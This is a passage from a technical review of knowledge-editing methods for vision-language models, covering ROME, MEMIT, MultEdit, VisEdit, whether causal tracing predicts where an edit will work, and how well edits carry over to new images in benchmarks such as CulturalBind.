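Different buildings could also have similar keys in LLaVA, because the phrase is the same for all of them and by layer 2 the model has had few layers in which to add information from the image. Venhoff and colleagues found that LLaVA recognises what is in an image only in its middle layers. If so, a layer 2 key may encode that the subject is a building more clearly than that it is the Space Needle, and an edit there would tend to spread to other buildings.

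### How ROME and MEMIT limit the damage

ROME tries to preserve the outputs for keys that the model commonly produces. Its new matrix has to map $k$ exactly to $z$, and among all matrices that do so, ROME picks the one that changes the outputs for typical keys the least. With $C$ for the covariance of the keys (the sum of $kk^\top$ over many inputs), the solution is

$$W = W' + \frac{(z - W'k)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1} k}$$

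Another input $k'$ now moves by the fraction $k^\top C^{-1} k' \,/\, k^\top C^{-1} k$ of the gap. This is still an overlap, but $C^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions that many keys have in common. A made-up example with keys of three numbers shows why that helps. Suppose nearly all keys are large in the first coordinate, so $C$ has 16 there and 1 in each of the other two places:

| Input | Key | Plain overlap | ROME's overlap |
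| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edited photograph | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same building, new photograph | (0.8, 0.48, 0.36) | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Different building | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 | 0.10 |

The covariance removes most of the unwanted shift while keeping most of the wanted shift. MultEdit lacks this correction because it penalizes all directions equally.

Copying ROME's covariance into a VLM might not fix this, because Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from Wikipedia text, and keys computed with an image present may be distributed differently. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing* that visual and textual representations can differ in scale, so that one dominates any statistic computed over both.

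MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extends the method to many facts at once. If the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys and the columns of $R$ are the gaps between wanted and current values, the change to one layer is

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

Here $C_0$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly the editor protects old knowledge. With a single edit and $C_0 = \lambda I$, this reduces to MultEdit's formula. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of the same objective, which is to preserve old associations while memorising new ones. ROME enforces the new association exactly, while MEMIT allows a small error so that it can solve for a whole batch of edits at once.

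MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first computes a target vector for the output of layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the difference between the current vector and the target, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT runs the model again after changing each layer, because every change alters the keys of the layers above.

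After MEMIT edited 10,000 facts in GPT-J, the model gave the new answer for 96.7% of them and for 89.7% of rewordings. Its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, compared with 27.0% before the edits. When ROME was applied to the same facts one after another, the model gave the new answer for only 21.0% of them, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

### Overlaps in real models

An editor needs high overlap for every wording of the edited fact and low overlap for everything else. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the keys of LLaMA-2, a text model, meet both requirements. They used ROME's covariance-weighted overlap, scaled so that the original key scores 1. Rewording the subject, for example "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia", usually lowered the score below 0.4, sometimes no higher than a random key's. Adding a long unrelated passage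 before the prompt lowered it to between 0.2 and 0.9.

They also found very similar keys for things that should stay separate. The closest match for "Michael Jordan" in a large sample of Wikipedia text was a passage about career assists that ended with "Kobe". Some of that similarity is reasonable, since both men are famous basketball players, but an edit about one could easily affect the other.

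ROME showed the same pattern, succeeding on 100% of the original prompts, 90% when a long passage came before the prompt, and only about 61% when the subject was reworded. Yan and colleagues trained an adapter that moves the keys of reworded subjects towards the edited key. Success rose from 61% to 88% on rewordings used in training and from 63% to 76% on new ones, while locality fell by 1.5 points. Because the adapter changes only the keys, the improvement is good evidence that mismatched keys caused many of the failures.

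Key overlap matters for ordinary fine-tuning too, because one training step on a new fact approximately adds a column times $k^\top$ to the matrix, as a closed-form edit does. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) tested this in text models by varying the subjects of the new facts. Random identifiers, whose keys overlap least with those of real entities, caused at most 4 points of forgetting even after a million facts. Meaningful subjects caused much more. With 10,000 new facts, the ranking of four kinds of subject by overlap before training exactly matched their ranking by the forgetting they later caused.

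For VLMs, Gu and colleagues measured a related similarity in BLIP2, an older model. They compared the internal state at the end of the edited question with the state for other questions:

| Compared with the edited question | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- |
| A reworded question | 0.95 |
| A logically related question about the same image | 0.75 |
| An unrelated question about the same image | 0.68 |
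| An unrelated question without an image | 0.17 |

These are not MLP keys, so the shift formula does not apply to them directly. But if MLP keys had the same similarities, an edit with $\lambda = 0.1$ would move the related question 0.69 of the way and the unrelated one 0.62, so it would be hard to update one answer without disturbing the other.

Li, Zhang and colleagues counted how often edits spread too far or not far enough. They edited LLaVA-1.5 with M-ORE, which rewrites MLP output matrices, and looked only at edits that succeeded on the original input. Of these, 62.2% generalised properly, 28.6% failed on rewordings or alternative images, 7.2% disturbed unrelated answers, and 2.0% had both problems. More than a third therefore spread too far, not far enough, or both, though the exact shares depend on the cutoffs, which were 0.8 for generality and a much stricter 0.95 for locality.

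### What MultEdit achieved

Basu and colleagues tested MultEdit on about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered incorrectly, mostly about well-known places, people and companies. They set $\lambda$ to 0.01 and edited only layer 2. The average probability of the correct answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, and the edited model gave the right answer to every question. The probability was 0.76 on reworded questions. Accuracy on unrelated visual questions fell by 1.5%.

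They also added facts about rare landmarks, such as which country an island or house is in. After the edits, the correct answer had an average probability of 0.83, or 0.79 when they reworded the question, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.4%. In both tests, MultEdit did less damage than fine-tuning, with or without a limit on how much the weights could change.

These results are strong for such a small intervention, but they cover the easier part of the problem. Basu and colleagues tested generalisation by rewording the question while keeping the same photograph. A reworded question that still contains "this building" produces a similar key, so the edit should carry over according to the formula. They did not try a new photograph of the same landmark, which would have been a harder test.

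Their locality test has a similar gap. The unrelated questions came from other datasets, one of general knowledge and one about film directors. If the edit made the model place every building in Seattle, a question about a director's films would probably not reveal it, but asking the edited question about a different building would.

### Changing the visual tokens instead

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Analysis Meets Model Editing*, started from a different account of how LLaVA works. They estimated each layer's direct contribution to the answer and found that deep layers contribute most. They then added noise to one visual token at a time and measured how much the attention output at the last position changed. In the deep layers, the tokens with the largest effect covered the object in the question. They concluded that early layers gather the meaning of the question,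 and deeper layers retrieve the answer from the relevant part of the image.

Their editor, VisEdit, therefore leaves the model's weights alone and changes the visual tokens on their way to those deep layers. It inserts a trained adapter before a high-contribution layer. To make an edit, it runs the photograph, question and target answer through the model and stores the resulting vectors at that layer. When a new input arrives, the adapter uses attention to calculate an addition to each visual token from the stored vectors:

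$$\text{new token} = \text{old token} + c \times \text{addition}$$

A component called the influence mapper compares each token with the end of the edited question and sets that token's $c$ between 0 and 1, so that the edit changes the banana but not the table. Chen, Zhang and colleagues train the adapter in advance on many example edits, with separate penalties for failed edits, poor generalisation and changed answers to unrelated questions.

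On visual questions from the MMEdit benchmark, VisEdit achieved 96.0% edit success, 94.7% image generality and 94.1% image locality in LLaVA-1.5. Text locality was 100% because a question without an image has no visual tokens to change. Removing the influence mapper lowered image locality to 83.8% but edit success only to 93.1%, so the mapper mainly keeps the edit from affecting other images. In BLIP2, the adapter worked best before layer 19, which the attribution analysis had selected. Edit success was 98.8% there, compared with 95.1% at layer 0 and 86.2% at layer 30.

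Later tests used harder comparisons. On VLKEB, where the unrelated images resemble the edited one, Gu and colleagues measured 74.7% image locality for VisEdit in Gemma 3 and 70.7% in InternVL3.5. When they asked an unrelated question about the edited image, the answer stayed the same in 47.8% of cases in BLIP2, 43.3% in Gemma 3 and 16.3% in InternVL3.5. The influence mapper can find the right region of a picture, but several questions can concern the same region.

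*DualEdit* (2025), a successor to VisEdit, edits both visual and text representations. It applies the edit only when the last token's representation is similar enough to that of the edited example. Gu and colleagues trained a classifier to make this decision better, which reduced the similarity between the edited question and unrelated questions about the same image from 0.68 to 0.30. With the classifier, their own editor preserved 86.2% of the answers to such unrelated questions in BLIP2, but only 23.5% in InternVL3.5. Separating related from unrelated inputs is therefore still a problem when a trained classifier replaces the dot product.

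### Fitting one edit to many inputs

ROME averages its key over many contexts, and the same idea has since helped with a closed-form edit in a VLM. *Lost in Read-out* (Li, Cai and colleagues, November 2026) edited how models judge the technical quality of photographs. The score for a picture is how strongly the model favors "good" over "poor" as the next word. These scores agree only moderately with human ratings, although simple linear classifiers can read the quality quite accurately from the last language-model layer. The models apparently encode the quality but use that information poorly when choosing the word.

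The edit rewrites one neuron in the last MLP layer. In these models, a neuron's output is

$$a(x)\,(u^\top x)\,d$$

where $x$ is the input to the layer, $a(x)$ is a gate, $u$ is the pattern the neuron responds to, and $d$ is its stored vector. Li, Cai and colleagues pick a neuron whose gate is almost constant. They replace $d$ with a direction that favours "good" over "poor", and fit a new $u$ to human ratings of 2,000 images. The fit is again a least-squares problem with a penalty on size, and takes about two seconds to solve once the model's internal states are stored.

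AI agents running Claude Opus 5.5 came up with the single-neuron design while trying to improve the score under one prompt, and their edits did not carry over to other prompts. The researchers then fitted the neuron to 12 prompts at once and compared the two approaches on Qwen3.5-0.8B:

| Version | Correlation with human ratings, fitted prompts | Correlation, 12 new prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | | 0.64 |
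| Fitted to one prompt | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Fitted to 12 prompts | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The one-prompt edit looks better when tested on the prompt it was fitted to, and clearly worse on other prompts. This edit adjusts a scale of judgement and stores no fact about an entity, so it is only indirect evidence about knowledge editing. But it suggests an experiment in which a visual fact is fitted to several photographs instead of one.

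MEMIT's formula shows what to expect. Suppose an editor uses $n$ photographs of one building, with keys of length 1 and an overlap of $\rho$ between any two, and all need the same correction. With $C_0 = \lambda I$, an input whose key has overlap $s$ with each of them moves by the fraction

$$\frac{n\,s}{\lambda + 1 + (n-1)\,\rho}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, a new photograph of the building, also with overlap 0.5, moves 0.45 of the way after an edit with one photograph and 0.89 after an edit with ten. A different building with overlap 0.3 moves 0.27 of the way after one and 0.54 after ten. Using more photographs increases both shifts by the same factor, so the editor still needs something like ROME's covariance to limit the unwanted shift in the other building.

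The image-quality edit had side effects of this kind. Its neuron is active at every token, including in text without images. Before the edit, Qwen3.5-0.8B was more likely to output "good" after a positive film review than after a negative one, and the edit reversed this pattern. Answers to factual questions did not change, and accuracy on questions about visual details changed by at most 0.3 points. The benefit was also narrow, as the edit hardly changed answers to yes-or-no questions about image quality or ratings from 1 to 5.

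Li, Cai and colleagues tried to protect text by requiring the new $u$ to have zero overlap with the internal states of 130 sentences, so the new pattern contributes nothing for those sentences. On other film reviews, the constrained edit kept 87% of the original preference in the smallest Qwen model, but only 21% to 24% in the two larger ones they tested.

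## Does the location found predict where an edit will work?

Locate-then-edit methods are based on the assumption that a fact is best edited where tracing finds it. MultEdit's results fit this assumption, because its edits worked best at layer 2, one of the layers that tracing identified. But one match between two averages is a weak test. A stronger test is to check, for each fact separately, whether edits succeed at the layers with large tracing effects. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) ran this test on text models in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found almost no relation between tracing effects and edit success.

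### Fact by fact in GPT-J

Hase and colleagues used 652 facts from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each true statement with a false target for editing. They chose facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer text model, already completed correctly, so that there was stored knowledge to find. For each fact, they took two measurements at a range of layers.

The first was the tracing effect, meaning the share of the lost probability that came back when they restored MLP outputs in five neighbouring layers. They kept the largest effect over all token positions. The second was how well ROME worked at that layer. With $o'$ for the false target, they scored an edit by how far it raised the target's probability towards 1:

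$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(o') - P_{\text{before}}(o')}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(o')}$$

Suppose an edit is meant to make a model say that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden, and it raises the probability of "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.90. The score is 0.88 / 0.98, or about 0.90.

Facts with a strong trace at a given layer were generally no easier to edit there. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between trace strength and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts had their strongest trace at layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the layers that MEMIT edits, yet ROME and MEMIT could still rewrite facts at their usual layers.

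Hase and colleagues also calculated how well the choice of layer and the tracing effect explained the variation in rewrite scores across all facts and layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, which is 0.1 percentage points more than the choice of layer alone.

Most of the 94.7% of variation explained by choice of layer must come from the difference between layer 28, the last layer, and the others, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every other layer tested. ROME makes its change at the last token of the subject, and after the final MLP there is no attention left to carry the change to the end of the prompt. At layer 6, the average score was 99%, so there was little variation for tracing to predict.

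In other results from the same study, layer choice leaves more of the variation unexplained, but tracing accounts for only a little of it. When edits were scored on reworded prompts, layer choice explained 27.9% of the variation for ROME, and adding tracing raised this to 30.3%. For fine-tuning a single layer, with a cap on how far each weight could move, the figures on the original prompts were 75.6% and 75.8%. The conclusion also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and with a different way of locating facts, which sets activations to zero and measures the damage.

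Tracing might fail to predict where an edit will work if a fact is spread over the whole model, because an edit to any layer would then change part of it. To test this, Hase and colleagues looked separately at the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. For those facts, tracing added 0.2 points.

Noise in the traces could hide a real correlation, since the strongest layer for a fact can change with the wording of the prompt. With 652 facts, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.04, so a true correlation of 0.3 would still be detectable unless noise reduced it by around three quarters. Traces that noisy would be of little use for choosing a layer to edit.

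### Making the edit more like the trace

Tracing restores a true answer after noise has hidden the subject, while ROME installs a false answer on a clean prompt. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four variants of the editing problem, some closer to tracing, with four editors: ROME, MEMIT, and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five.

| Editing problem | What the edit does | Most that tracing added, in points of variance explained |
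| --- | --- | --- |
| Error Injection (the standard one) | Makes "Sweden" likely | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | Makes likely whatever the model answers when noise hides the subject | 1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | Makes "Spain" unlikely | 0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | Makes "Spain" more likely than before | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | Makes "Spain" likely even though noise hides the subject | 3.2 |

Tracing helps predict edit success only for Fact Forcing, and only slightly. With fine-tuning of five layers, it raised the variance explained from 63.4% to 66.6%, a small but statistically significant increase. The noise in the Fact Forcing prompt is probably the reason, because Fact Amplification has the same target and differs only in using a clean prompt. Fact Forcing has little practical value, since it is seldom useful for a model to name the right country for a subject obscured by noise.

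Tracing added at most 0.3 points for Fact Erasure. This result is more surprising because one would expect a fact's location to matter most when the aim is to remove it, which is also the hope behind localized unlearning.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. A large enough addition at one layer can then override what several others contribute.

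ROME's procedure makes edits likely to work even at sites that don't store the old fact. Its search for a new value runs through all the later layers and stops only when the new answer is probable. If those layers still favour the old answer, the search finds a value strong enough to override them, so the edit can succeed without removing the old fact.

Hase and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this explanation. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so the layers are not interchangeable, and it should matter where new information enters. The choice of layer may matter more for side effects than for success. When Hase and colleagues measured whether the edited model still described the subject as it had before, edits to later layers generally did better than edits to earlier ones, roughly the opposite of the pattern for their other scores.

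### Edits at random places

Researchers often edit the place they have located and take a change in the model's behaviour as confirmation that they found the right place. Basu and colleagues used MultEdit in this way to support their traces of LLaVA.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this kind of argument on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a text model. They started from an existing method that trains a simple classifier on the output of each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to tell true answers from false ones. The method then shifts the outputs of the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers in the direction that separates true from false. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the shift worked far better at these heads than at 16 random ones.

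Then they replaced the simple shift with the best edit they could find, a small weight change trained to favour truthful answers over false ones and allowed to act only through a given set of heads. At the 16 chosen heads, this did about as well as training all the heads at once. Random sets of 16 heads often did just as well, so the result is weak evidence for the chosen location.

Most of the chosen heads' earlier advantage disappeared with a better edit, so it seems to have come from the weak editing method. The classifier and the shift come from the same activations, so a head where the classifier does badly also gets a poor shift.

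Wang and Veitch also tried edits through a single head. Of 24 heads chosen at random, five matched the result of training all of them, and none of the five had an accurate classifier. So even a very small edit that works perfectly does not identify a unique location. But the other 19 heads did not match that result, so location matters once the edit is small enough.

This experiment concerns a general tendency rather than individual facts, and it locates heads with classifiers instead of tracing, so it applies to MultEdit only by analogy. By the same logic, however, MultEdit's success at layer 2 is only weak evidence that LLaVA stores facts there.

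### Two diffusion language models

Even comparing averages can lead to different conclusions for similar models. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced facts in LLaDA and Dream, two text models that fill in a row of blanks over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They then applied MEMIT to every window of four neighbouring layers.

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that tracing and editing put the layer windows in the same order. The correlation was 0.98 for LLaDA and 0.33 for Dream. The traces were probably accurate in both models, because two other ways of locating facts agreed closely with tracing (0.90 to 0.98).

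In Dream, tracing effects weakened after the early and middle layers, while edits worked across a much broader range of layers. When success is nearly the same at many layers, tiny differences determine how the layers rank. The correlation of 0.33 therefore more likely reflects how little the exact layer matters in Dream than a bad choice of layer by tracing. Both correlations compare layer averages from two different sets of facts, so even the correlation of 0.98 cannot show that tracing works for a single fact.

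The strength of a trace was also a poor guide to editing success across models. Park and Jo divided the facts into three groups by each model's confidence. At the best layer, restoration recovered 17% to 31% of the lost probability in LLaDA, depending on the group, and 65% to 86% in LLaMA-3, an ordinary text model of the same size. Yet edits succeeded on 91% of facts in LLaDA and 99% in LLaMA-3.

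A good location did not guarantee a successful edit either. In LLaDA, edits worked in 59.5% of cases with two-token answers but only 26.5% with four-token answers, because the search for the new value covered only the case where the whole answer was still blank. Including partly filled answers in the search recovered most of the loss. Park and Jo ended up choosing their edit layers by trying them rather than relying on the traces.

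### How a layer can be best on average and predict nothing

Meng and colleagues chose ROME's layer from average traces, and ROME works well there. This is compatible with the finding by Hase and colleagues, as a made-up example with four facts and two layers shows:

| Fact | Tracing effect, early layer | Tracing effect, late layer | Edit success, early layer | Edit success, late layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
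| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

On average, the early layer has both the larger tracing effect and the higher edit success. Within each layer, however, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success is exactly zero. Fact D has its larger tracing effect in the late layer, but editing the early layer still works better for it.

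This pattern arises if edit success depends mainly on conditions that all facts share. An edit needs a layer where the key already identifies the subject and enough layers remain to use the new value. Both conditions depend on the model's architecture and training, and they vary much more between layers than between facts. Average traces can reflect the same conditions, because later layers must also use a restored activation. Differences between the traces of individual facts could then reflect where each old answer comes from, which an edit can override.

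Choosing a separate layer for each fact may also help little. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) compares editing each fact in a text model at its own best layer with editing all facts at the single layer that works best across the dataset. The single layer did almost as well. If that holds generally, even perfectly predicting the best layer for each fact would improve edit success only slightly.

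### What is known for vision-language models

No published study seems to have compared tracing effects with edit success fact by fact in a VLM. The available evidence consists of averages and comparisons between large parts of the model.

Basu and colleagues came closest to testing this when they applied MultEdit to early, middle and late layers of LLaVA. Editing early layers worked best on average, which agrees with their tracing results. Editing the middle and late layers also corrected a fair number of answers, and Basu and colleagues note that this resembles the result of Hase and colleagues.

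The advantage of early layers can be explained without assuming that facts are stored there. One explanation is that MultEdit always edits at the phrase that refers to the picture. Attention passes information on from that phrase mainly in layers 16 and 17, so an edit to a later layer has little chance of affecting the answer.

The second possible explanation is the constant $\lambda$. By the formula for MultEdit, the edited input moves $\|k\|^2 / (\lambda + \|k\|^2)$ of the way to its target, so the same $\lambda$ weakens the edit more at a layer with shorter keys. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the input moves 99% of the way for a key of length 1 but only 50% for a key of length 0.1. If the comparison used one $\lambda$ for all layers, this effect could explain part of the difference. On EC-Bench, a later benchmark, edits to shallow and deep layers of LLaVA both reach about 99% success, though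 their side effects differ.

Cheng and colleagues compared parts of the model instead of layers. On the visual questions in MMEdit, MEND reached 99.4% edit success in BLIP-2's language model and 65.2% in what they call the vision module. This module is the Q-Former, a small transformer between the vision encoder and the language model, so this report treats it as part of the projector. They suggest that the last language-model layers are easier to edit because they directly control the output, while the Q-Former only changes the language model's input.

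But which part gives better results depends on the editor. With plain fine-tuning, the Q-Former did slightly better than the last language-model layer, at 61% against 58%. In MiniGPT-4, the figures were 73% and 70% when the score gave credit for each correct token, but 36.3% and 0.1% when the whole answer had to match. These parts weren't chosen by tracing, so the comparison shows which part a given editor can change most easily, but is little evidence of where the knowledge is.

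Another approach skips tracing and learns where to edit. *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used it to correct mistakes in image classifiers, such as a volleyball labelled as a basketball. These classifiers have the same basic design as the vision encoder of a VLM, but output a category instead of text.

The researchers first fine-tuned different groups of three neighbouring layers and found that MLP layers 8–10 (of 12) gave the best balance between fixing similar errors and preserving other answers. They then trained a hypernetwork, a second network that takes the misclassified image as input and selects which weights in those layers to change. It was trained to make successful edits with as few weights as possible, which did not require finding where information was stored.

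The learned selections carried some information about the type of error, since they overlapped heavily for images with the same kind of error and much less for images with different kinds. But when Yang and colleagues replaced them with random selections of the same size, the learned ones were clearly better only when the edit changed less than 1.65% of the model's weights. This fits the single-head result from Wang and Veitch. An edit can succeed almost anywhere if it can change enough weights, and location becomes important when it can change only a few.

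### Location and the kind of knowledge that changes

Defenders of localization can reply that edit success is the wrong thing to predict. In a VLM, the location of an edit might instead determine whether it changes which person the model identifies in a picture or a fact about that person. Hase and colleagues could not test this because their text prompts already named the subject.

Zhang and colleagues have the most relevant data. They fine-tuned either the projector (their "vision" part, which again excludes the encoder) or the last language-model layer, and did this separately for image-entity bindings and entity-entity relations:

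| Edited knowledge | Model | Part | Edit success (%) | Locality (%) | Consistency (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binding | InstructBLIP | Projector | 89.6 | 0.3 | 38.1 |
| Binding | InstructBLIP | Last layer | 98.5 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| Binding | MiniGPT-v2 | Projector | 98.0 | 66.4 | 16.7 |
| Binding | MiniGPT-v2 | Last layer | 95.8 | 0.6 | 8.7 |
| Relation | InstructBLIP | Projector | 91.8 | 4.2 | 87.6 |
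| Relation | InstructBLIP | Last layer | 99.5 | 4.0 | 90.4 |
| Relation | MiniGPT-v2 | Projector | 98.8 | 24.8 | 31.7 |
| Relation | MiniGPT-v2 | Last layer | 97.4 | 2.0 | 91.2 |

The two parts differ little in edit success but do differ in consistency. After a binding edit that turns Messi into Ronaldo, the consistency question is about the person in the picture, and the correct answer is now Ronaldo's club. A model that has only learned to output "Ronaldo" fails. Editing the projector gave higher consistency in both models, as expected if the projector influences recognition. The highest consistency was only 38%, so most of these edits did not produce a usable new identity.

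The relation edits seem to show the opposite pattern, with an advantage for the language model, but this evidence is much weaker. The consistency question has the same answer that the edit taught, so a model that repeats this answer everywhere scores well. Locality of 2% to 4% after edits to the last layer suggests that this happened, and Zhang and colleagues also suspect overfitting. The projector was also at a disadvantage because the relation edits used a plain black image. Learning to produce the new answer from a black image would not necessarily make the projector produce it from a photograph.

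Some evidence suggests that the choice of component affects what kind of knowledge changes. This evidence comes from two older models and from fine-tuning, and it concerns large components that were not located by tracing. No one has tested whether tracing can distinguish between layers of the language model in the same way.

### An experiment that would decide

The missing experiment would use entities that a VLM can name from a photograph, and factual questions about them that it answers correctly both from the photograph and from the written name. For each entity, researchers would run two traces at every layer, one for "Who is this?" and one for the factual question. Both traces should corrupt the image, not the words, for example by swapping in another person's photograph.

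They would then edit every fact at every layer. The edits should be small enough that about half of them fail, which avoids the ceiling that complicates the GPT-J results. Scoring should use free generation and a second photograph. With $y_{f,l}$ for the success of editing fact $f$ at layer $l$, and $t_{f,l}$ for the tracing effect, the model to fit is

$$y_{f,l} = \alpha_l + \gamma_f + \beta\,t_{f,l} + \varepsilon_{f,l}$$

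Here $\alpha_l$ accounts for layers that are good to edit for all facts, $\gamma_f$ accounts for facts that are easy to edit at any layer, and $\varepsilon_{f,l}$ is the remaining error. If $\beta$ is clearly positive, tracing predicts where an individual edit will work. To see whether the effect is large enough to be useful, one could choose each fact's layer by its trace and compare the success rate with that of the best fixed layer.

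The same edits would test the reply about kinds of knowledge. If the reply is right, edits at any layers with a strong trace only for the name question should change the name and every visual answer that follows from it, but not the text-only fact. Edits at layers with a strong trace only for the factual question should change that fact, whether the question comes with a photograph or a written name, but not the person's identity. Layers with neither trace would serve as controls. If edits at all three kinds of layer have the same effects, tracing does not predict which kind of knowledge an edit will change either.

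This would not take much compute. For GPT-J, Hase and colleagues needed about twelve hours on one GPU to trace their 652 facts and about eight hours to edit them at eight layers with one method. A VLM of similar size would take longer, because each photograph adds hundreds of visual tokens to the input.

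## From one edited image to other images of the same thing

An edit to a VLM usually starts from one photograph, one question and one target answer. Suppose the photograph shows a musician playing a nadaswaram on a stage, and the edited model answers "nadaswaram". The model might now give that answer for this photograph only, for any picture of this musician, for any long wooden wind instrument, or whenever somebody asks "What is this instrument called?" The edit example is equally consistent with all of these. In a closed-form edit, the overlap between keys determines which other pictures get a different answer, but a single photograph provides no information about which ones should.

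Getting an edit made on one image to apply to other images is a mild problem for a named entity, since every photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge shows the same towers. An edit to a category, such as the nadaswaram (a South Indian wind instrument), can carry over only if the model already represents different nadaswarams similarly at the edited layer.

### Where the test images come from

Cheng and colleagues used pictures generated from one-line captions. Such a caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, so a generated street scene may lack the object the question is about.

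For VLKEB, Huang and colleagues started from several real photographs of each entity. They used CLIP to measure how similar the photographs were, then inspected the high-scoring pairs to confirm that both showed the same entity from different angles or with different appearances. The inspection keeps mismatched pairs out of the test, but the similarity filter makes the test easier because it removes pairs whose CLIP encodings differ a lot. One of the five models they edited, LLaVA-1.5, also uses a CLIP encoder.

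Du, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MMKE-Bench*, instead picked the second image at random from their images of the same thing and reused the question. Their 2,940 pieces of knowledge cover entities, referees' gestures, art styles and a user's own pets. A gesture is a category too, since many referees make it.

In CulturalBind, the second image shows another member of the same category. Based on the effect size that Nikandrou and colleagues report, the two images in a random VLKEB pair are more similar to each other than those in a random CulturalBind pair about 74% of the time.

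### Building CulturalBind

Nikandrou and colleagues collected candidate concepts from Wikidata and from an earlier set of culture-specific concepts that native speakers had checked. They kept categories that people can recognise by sight, such as instruments, dishes, animal breeds and festivals. They used GPT-5.2 to remove images that did not show the concept clearly or that contained its name as text, which a model could read instead of recognising the concept. After removing another 96 images by hand, they had 1,090 concepts and 3,216 images, or about three per concept. Foods and drinks make up nearly 40% of the concepts, and relatively few concepts come from Africa and the Americas.

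Before editing anything, they tested how well the models could already describe and recognise the concepts. Given only the name, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL could describe 56% of the concepts, but it scored only 35% at naming them from images. The 32-billion-parameter version could describe 77% but scored only 36% at naming. For many concepts, then, an edit only has to connect a picture to a name that the model can already explain, which should be easier than teaching it something entirely new.

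The edits came from 871 recognition failures in Qwen3-VL 4B, 864 in Qwen3-VL 8B and 796 in Gemma 3 12B. In the main experiment, the researchers applied each edit separately to the original model and tested it on a different image of the same concept.

The study did not use causal tracing to choose the edit sites. Fine-tuning updated either the projector or the MLP output matrix of the last language-model layer, and MEND also edited the last layer. For GRACE and WISE, the researchers tried several middle and late layers and kept the one with the best average score on separate development examples. They tested no closed-form editor such as ROME. The results are therefore evidence about localized updates in general, but they don't show whether tracing would have found better sites.

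### Single edits

The results for Qwen3-VL 4B, in percent, show that edit success is a poor predictor of performance on other images. One version of WISE is trained on unrelated text questions to determine when to use the edited weights, and the other is trained on unrelated image questions.

| Editor | Edit success | Text generality | Image generality | Image locality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
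| Fine-tuning, projector | 98.5 | 79.7 | 25.1 | 77.7 |
| Fine-tuning, last layer | 100.0 | 79.8 | 63.4 | 84.2 |
| MEND | 92.3 | 88.1 | 85.9 | 82.3 |
| WISE, trained on image questions | 83.8 | 85.5 | 79.6 | 72.9 |
| WISE, trained on text questions | 100.0 | 97.7 | 98.1 | 38.4 |
| IKE | 99.7 | 98.9 | 99.8 | 31.7 |
| GRACE | 99.5 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 97.4 |

GRACE's edits almost never took effect outside the edited example, so its score of 4.6% is probably close to what the unedited model would get on the second image.

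Fine-tuning the projector corrected the model's answer for nearly every edited photograph, and the correction usually survived a reworded question. But it carried over to another image of the same concept only a quarter of the time. The rate was almost the same in Qwen3-VL 8B (22.6%) and Gemma 3 (22.5%). Gemma's projector has 4.4 million weights, while the two Qwen projectors have 27 and 40 million, so projector size is unlikely to explain the poor transfer. A more likely reason is that the projector processes small groups of patches separately, so training it on one photograph mostly changes how the model treats the patches in that photograph.

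Fine-tuning the last layer did much better, at 63.4%. By that layer, the vector at the end of the question combines information from the whole image and the question. However, some of the gain could come from the model becoming more likely to answer "nadaswaram" to any question about an instrument's name.

The image-locality scores cannot rule this out. Nikandrou and colleagues drew the unrelated questions from VQA-v2, a general set of questions about everyday photographs, choosing those most similar to each edit. A model that called every wind instrument a nadaswaram could still pass most of them. A better control would show the model an oboe and ask the same question as in the edit. CulturalBind already contains material for such a test, because one of its sources pairs concepts that look or work alike.

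IKE's 99.8% is poor evidence of visual learning. Its prompt contains the new answer and 32 worked examples, so the model can repeat that answer whatever the picture shows. IKE's image locality of 31.7% suggests that this often happened. WISE has a similar weakness when it learns from text questions, because they don't train it to distinguish one picture from another.

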